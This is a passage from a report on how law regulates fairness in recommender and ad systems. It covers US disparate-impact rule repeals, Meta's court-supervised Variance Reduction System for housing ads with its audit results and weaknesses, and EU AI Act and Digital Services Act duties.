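Agencies then began to change their rules. National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) decided in September 2025 to prioritise intentional discrimination, and that the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its regulations that December. In January 2026, HUD proposed to repeal its 2013 disparate-impact regulations, which would leave the standards entirely to the courts, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reports that the Transportation Department announced a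 similar repeal in June, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the Education Department followed in July. The transport and education rules mainly bind organisations that receive federal money, so HUD's proposal matters more to a private platform that shows housing adverts.

None of this repeals the statutes. Only Congress can remove disparate impact from Title VII, and people can still bring their own cases. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* concludes that protection under the Fair Housing Act would survive the repeal of HUD's rule but would be harder to enforce. States also have their own laws, and the fair-housing group NFHA (2026) reported that 14 state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment,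 education and healthcare. A platform therefore faces less pressure from federal agencies than in 2024, but much the same risk from private plaintiffs and some states.

### A legal cap on gaps in housing adverts

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its delivery of housing adverts on Facebook discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. They settled within a week. Meta paid the maximum civil penalty, $115,054, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*. It also agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which limits the difference between the people who could have seen an advert and those who did.

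"Variance" has a special meaning here. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

variance = ½ × Σ |group's eligible share − group's share of the advert's impressions|

An impression is one showing of an advert. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50%, but men get 40% of the impressions and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%. This is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the eligible shares. A group's eligible share depends on how many adverts of any kind it saw in the previous 30 days, so a group that uses Meta's services less has a lower eligible share.

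In January 2023 the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sent the court the agreed limits, which became stricter in three stages. For housing adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, Meta had to keep the variance within each limit for at least these percentages of adverts:

| Limit on variance | By April 2023 | By August 2023 | By December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
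| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

Slightly lower percentages applied to the wider set of adverts with at least 300 impressions.

Meta's system works through the auction that decides which advert a user sees. It measures the variance while an advert runs, then raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular viewers. The adjustment works much like λ in the Lagrange formula, where a penalty enforces a cap. The program that chooses the adjustment receives the overall variance and a numerical summary of the viewer. It doesn't receive anyone's race or sex, but the summary can be correlated with both. The Justice Department accepted this design in a settlement, which doesn't set a precedent for other companies.

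A consulting firm, Guidehouse, checked Meta's compliance. For adverts with more than 1,000 impressions and the 10% limit, it confirmed these results:

| Reporting period | Sex: required | Sex: achieved | Race: required | Race: achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–December 2023 | 91.7% | 94.8% | 81.0% | 82.3% |
| May–August 2024 | 91.7% | 95.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |

The margin for race was only 1.3 percentage points in late 2023. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found a fault that made some samples of eligible users in that period smaller than intended, but calculated that it could not have changed the verdict. Meta supplied aggregated data, so Guidehouse could verify the calculations much better than the figures that went into them. Imana and colleagues also point out that Meta proposed and paid the reviewer.

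The agreement was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta no longer has to meet these limits under court supervision. The Fair Housing Act still applies to its adverts, but it sets no percentage limits.

### What the cap left out

Imana and colleagues tested the system with 36 pairs of identical adverts, labelling one of each pair as a housing advert to switch the system on. The adverts were for things like golf, hair products and university courses, because Meta can reject real housing adverts that lack the label. Without the system, the variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15.

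This result is partly circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the adverts with the system switched on, and those adverts were bound to be fairly close to their own average. The raw figures for the hair product are more convincing. Black users' share of impressions was 60–65% without the system and 43–44% with it.

With the smaller gap, adverts reached 9.82% fewer people on average for the same budget, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, the advert reached fewer people in both groups, which is levelling down. Each pair ran for one day on $20 per advert, and the two versions went to different audiences, so the exact percentages may not apply to large housing campaigns.

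The settlement's terms allow this because they limit the gap without setting a minimum for the number of people reached. Imana and colleagues identify two other weaknesses:

- The limits count impressions, not people. Showing an advert once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect equality.
- Every advert counts the same, whatever its size. In a sample of about 33,000 political adverts, the largest 19% received 78.9% of all impressions. If housing adverts are similar, Meta could meet the 81% requirement for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers don't show that it did.

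In tests, a different method, which splits an advert's budget, reached more people in every group than Meta's system and cost advertisers less. So at least part of the 9.82% loss came from Meta's implementation, and a regulator shouldn't treat the whole loss as an unavoidable result of narrowing the gap.

Meta chose to extend the system to job and credit adverts, where the settlement set no limits. When the researchers labelled the hair advert as a job or credit advert, Black users received 55–60% of impressions, much closer to their share without the system. This test used a single advert with three audiences per label, but it suggests that the percentages in the settlement affected who saw the advert.

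### Duties in the European Union

EU law's counterpart to disparate impact is indirect discrimination. A neutral practice is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The AI Act and the Digital Services Act add duties to look for such effects, but neither sets a maximum gap between groups.

The AI Act classifies systems for recruiting or selecting people as high-risk, including systems that place targeted job adverts or filter applications. A program that ranks applicants for an employer is clearly covered. A feed that ranks vacancies for job seekers may be too, depending on whether the vacancies count as targeted adverts. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take measures against them. It also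 lets them process sensitive data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, when they can't detect or correct bias otherwise. This could make it easier for platforms to measure gaps between groups when they would normally avoid collecting the group labels.

The original Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for recruitment systems, so a company needs to check which date is in force.

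Since February 2024, Article 27 of the Digital Services Act has required online platforms, except the smallest companies, to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and the reasons for those parameters' relative importance. A job site that gives applications more weight than clicks, for example, would have to say so and explain why. The article doesn't require the site to publish each group's utility.

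Articles 34 and 35 add duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess systemic risks every year, including harm to the right to non-discrimination, and consider how their recommender systems contribute. They must also take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. These duties first applied in August 2023, to services including Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn. A large difference in the job vacancies that men and women see could be a systemic risk, but a difference between fans of two film genres almost certainly isn't.

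The same large services must offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. This gives users more control over their data but may not help minorities. If the alternative ranks items by overall popularity, it favours the majority's tastes for the same reason that a single ranking for everyone does.

### Caps, penalties and duties to assess

The rules take different mathematical forms:

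| Rule | Closest form | Who sets the exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | A ban on some policies, whatever their gap | Nobody |
| Disparate impact | A check for a better alternative | Courts, case by case |
| Meta settlement | A cap that a set share of adverts must meet | The two parties |
| AI Act, Article 10 | A duty to assess and correct | Mostly the provider |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | A duty to assess and reduce risks | The platform first, then the regulator |

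Disparate impact law is closer to a test of whether a policy lies below the trade-off curve than to a cap on the gap. Once a plaintiff has shown a harmful effect and the defendant has justified the practice, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with less harm. A platform that always shows item v would have trouble defending itself, because a mixture of 40% x and 60% y has both higher welfare and a smaller gap. A platform that always shows x could reply that every alternative lowers total welfare. A court would then have to decide whether welfare, or the engagement used as a proxy for it, is important enough to justify a gap of 0.8.

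None of these rules works like the penalised objective, W − λD, which subtracts λ for every unit of gap. Fines under the Digital Services Act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, but they punish failure to carry out a duty and don't rise steadily with the gap. Even the Meta settlement specified only how much inequality was acceptable, not how much reach advertisers and users could lose to meet that limit, so Meta's engineers decided that when they designed the system.
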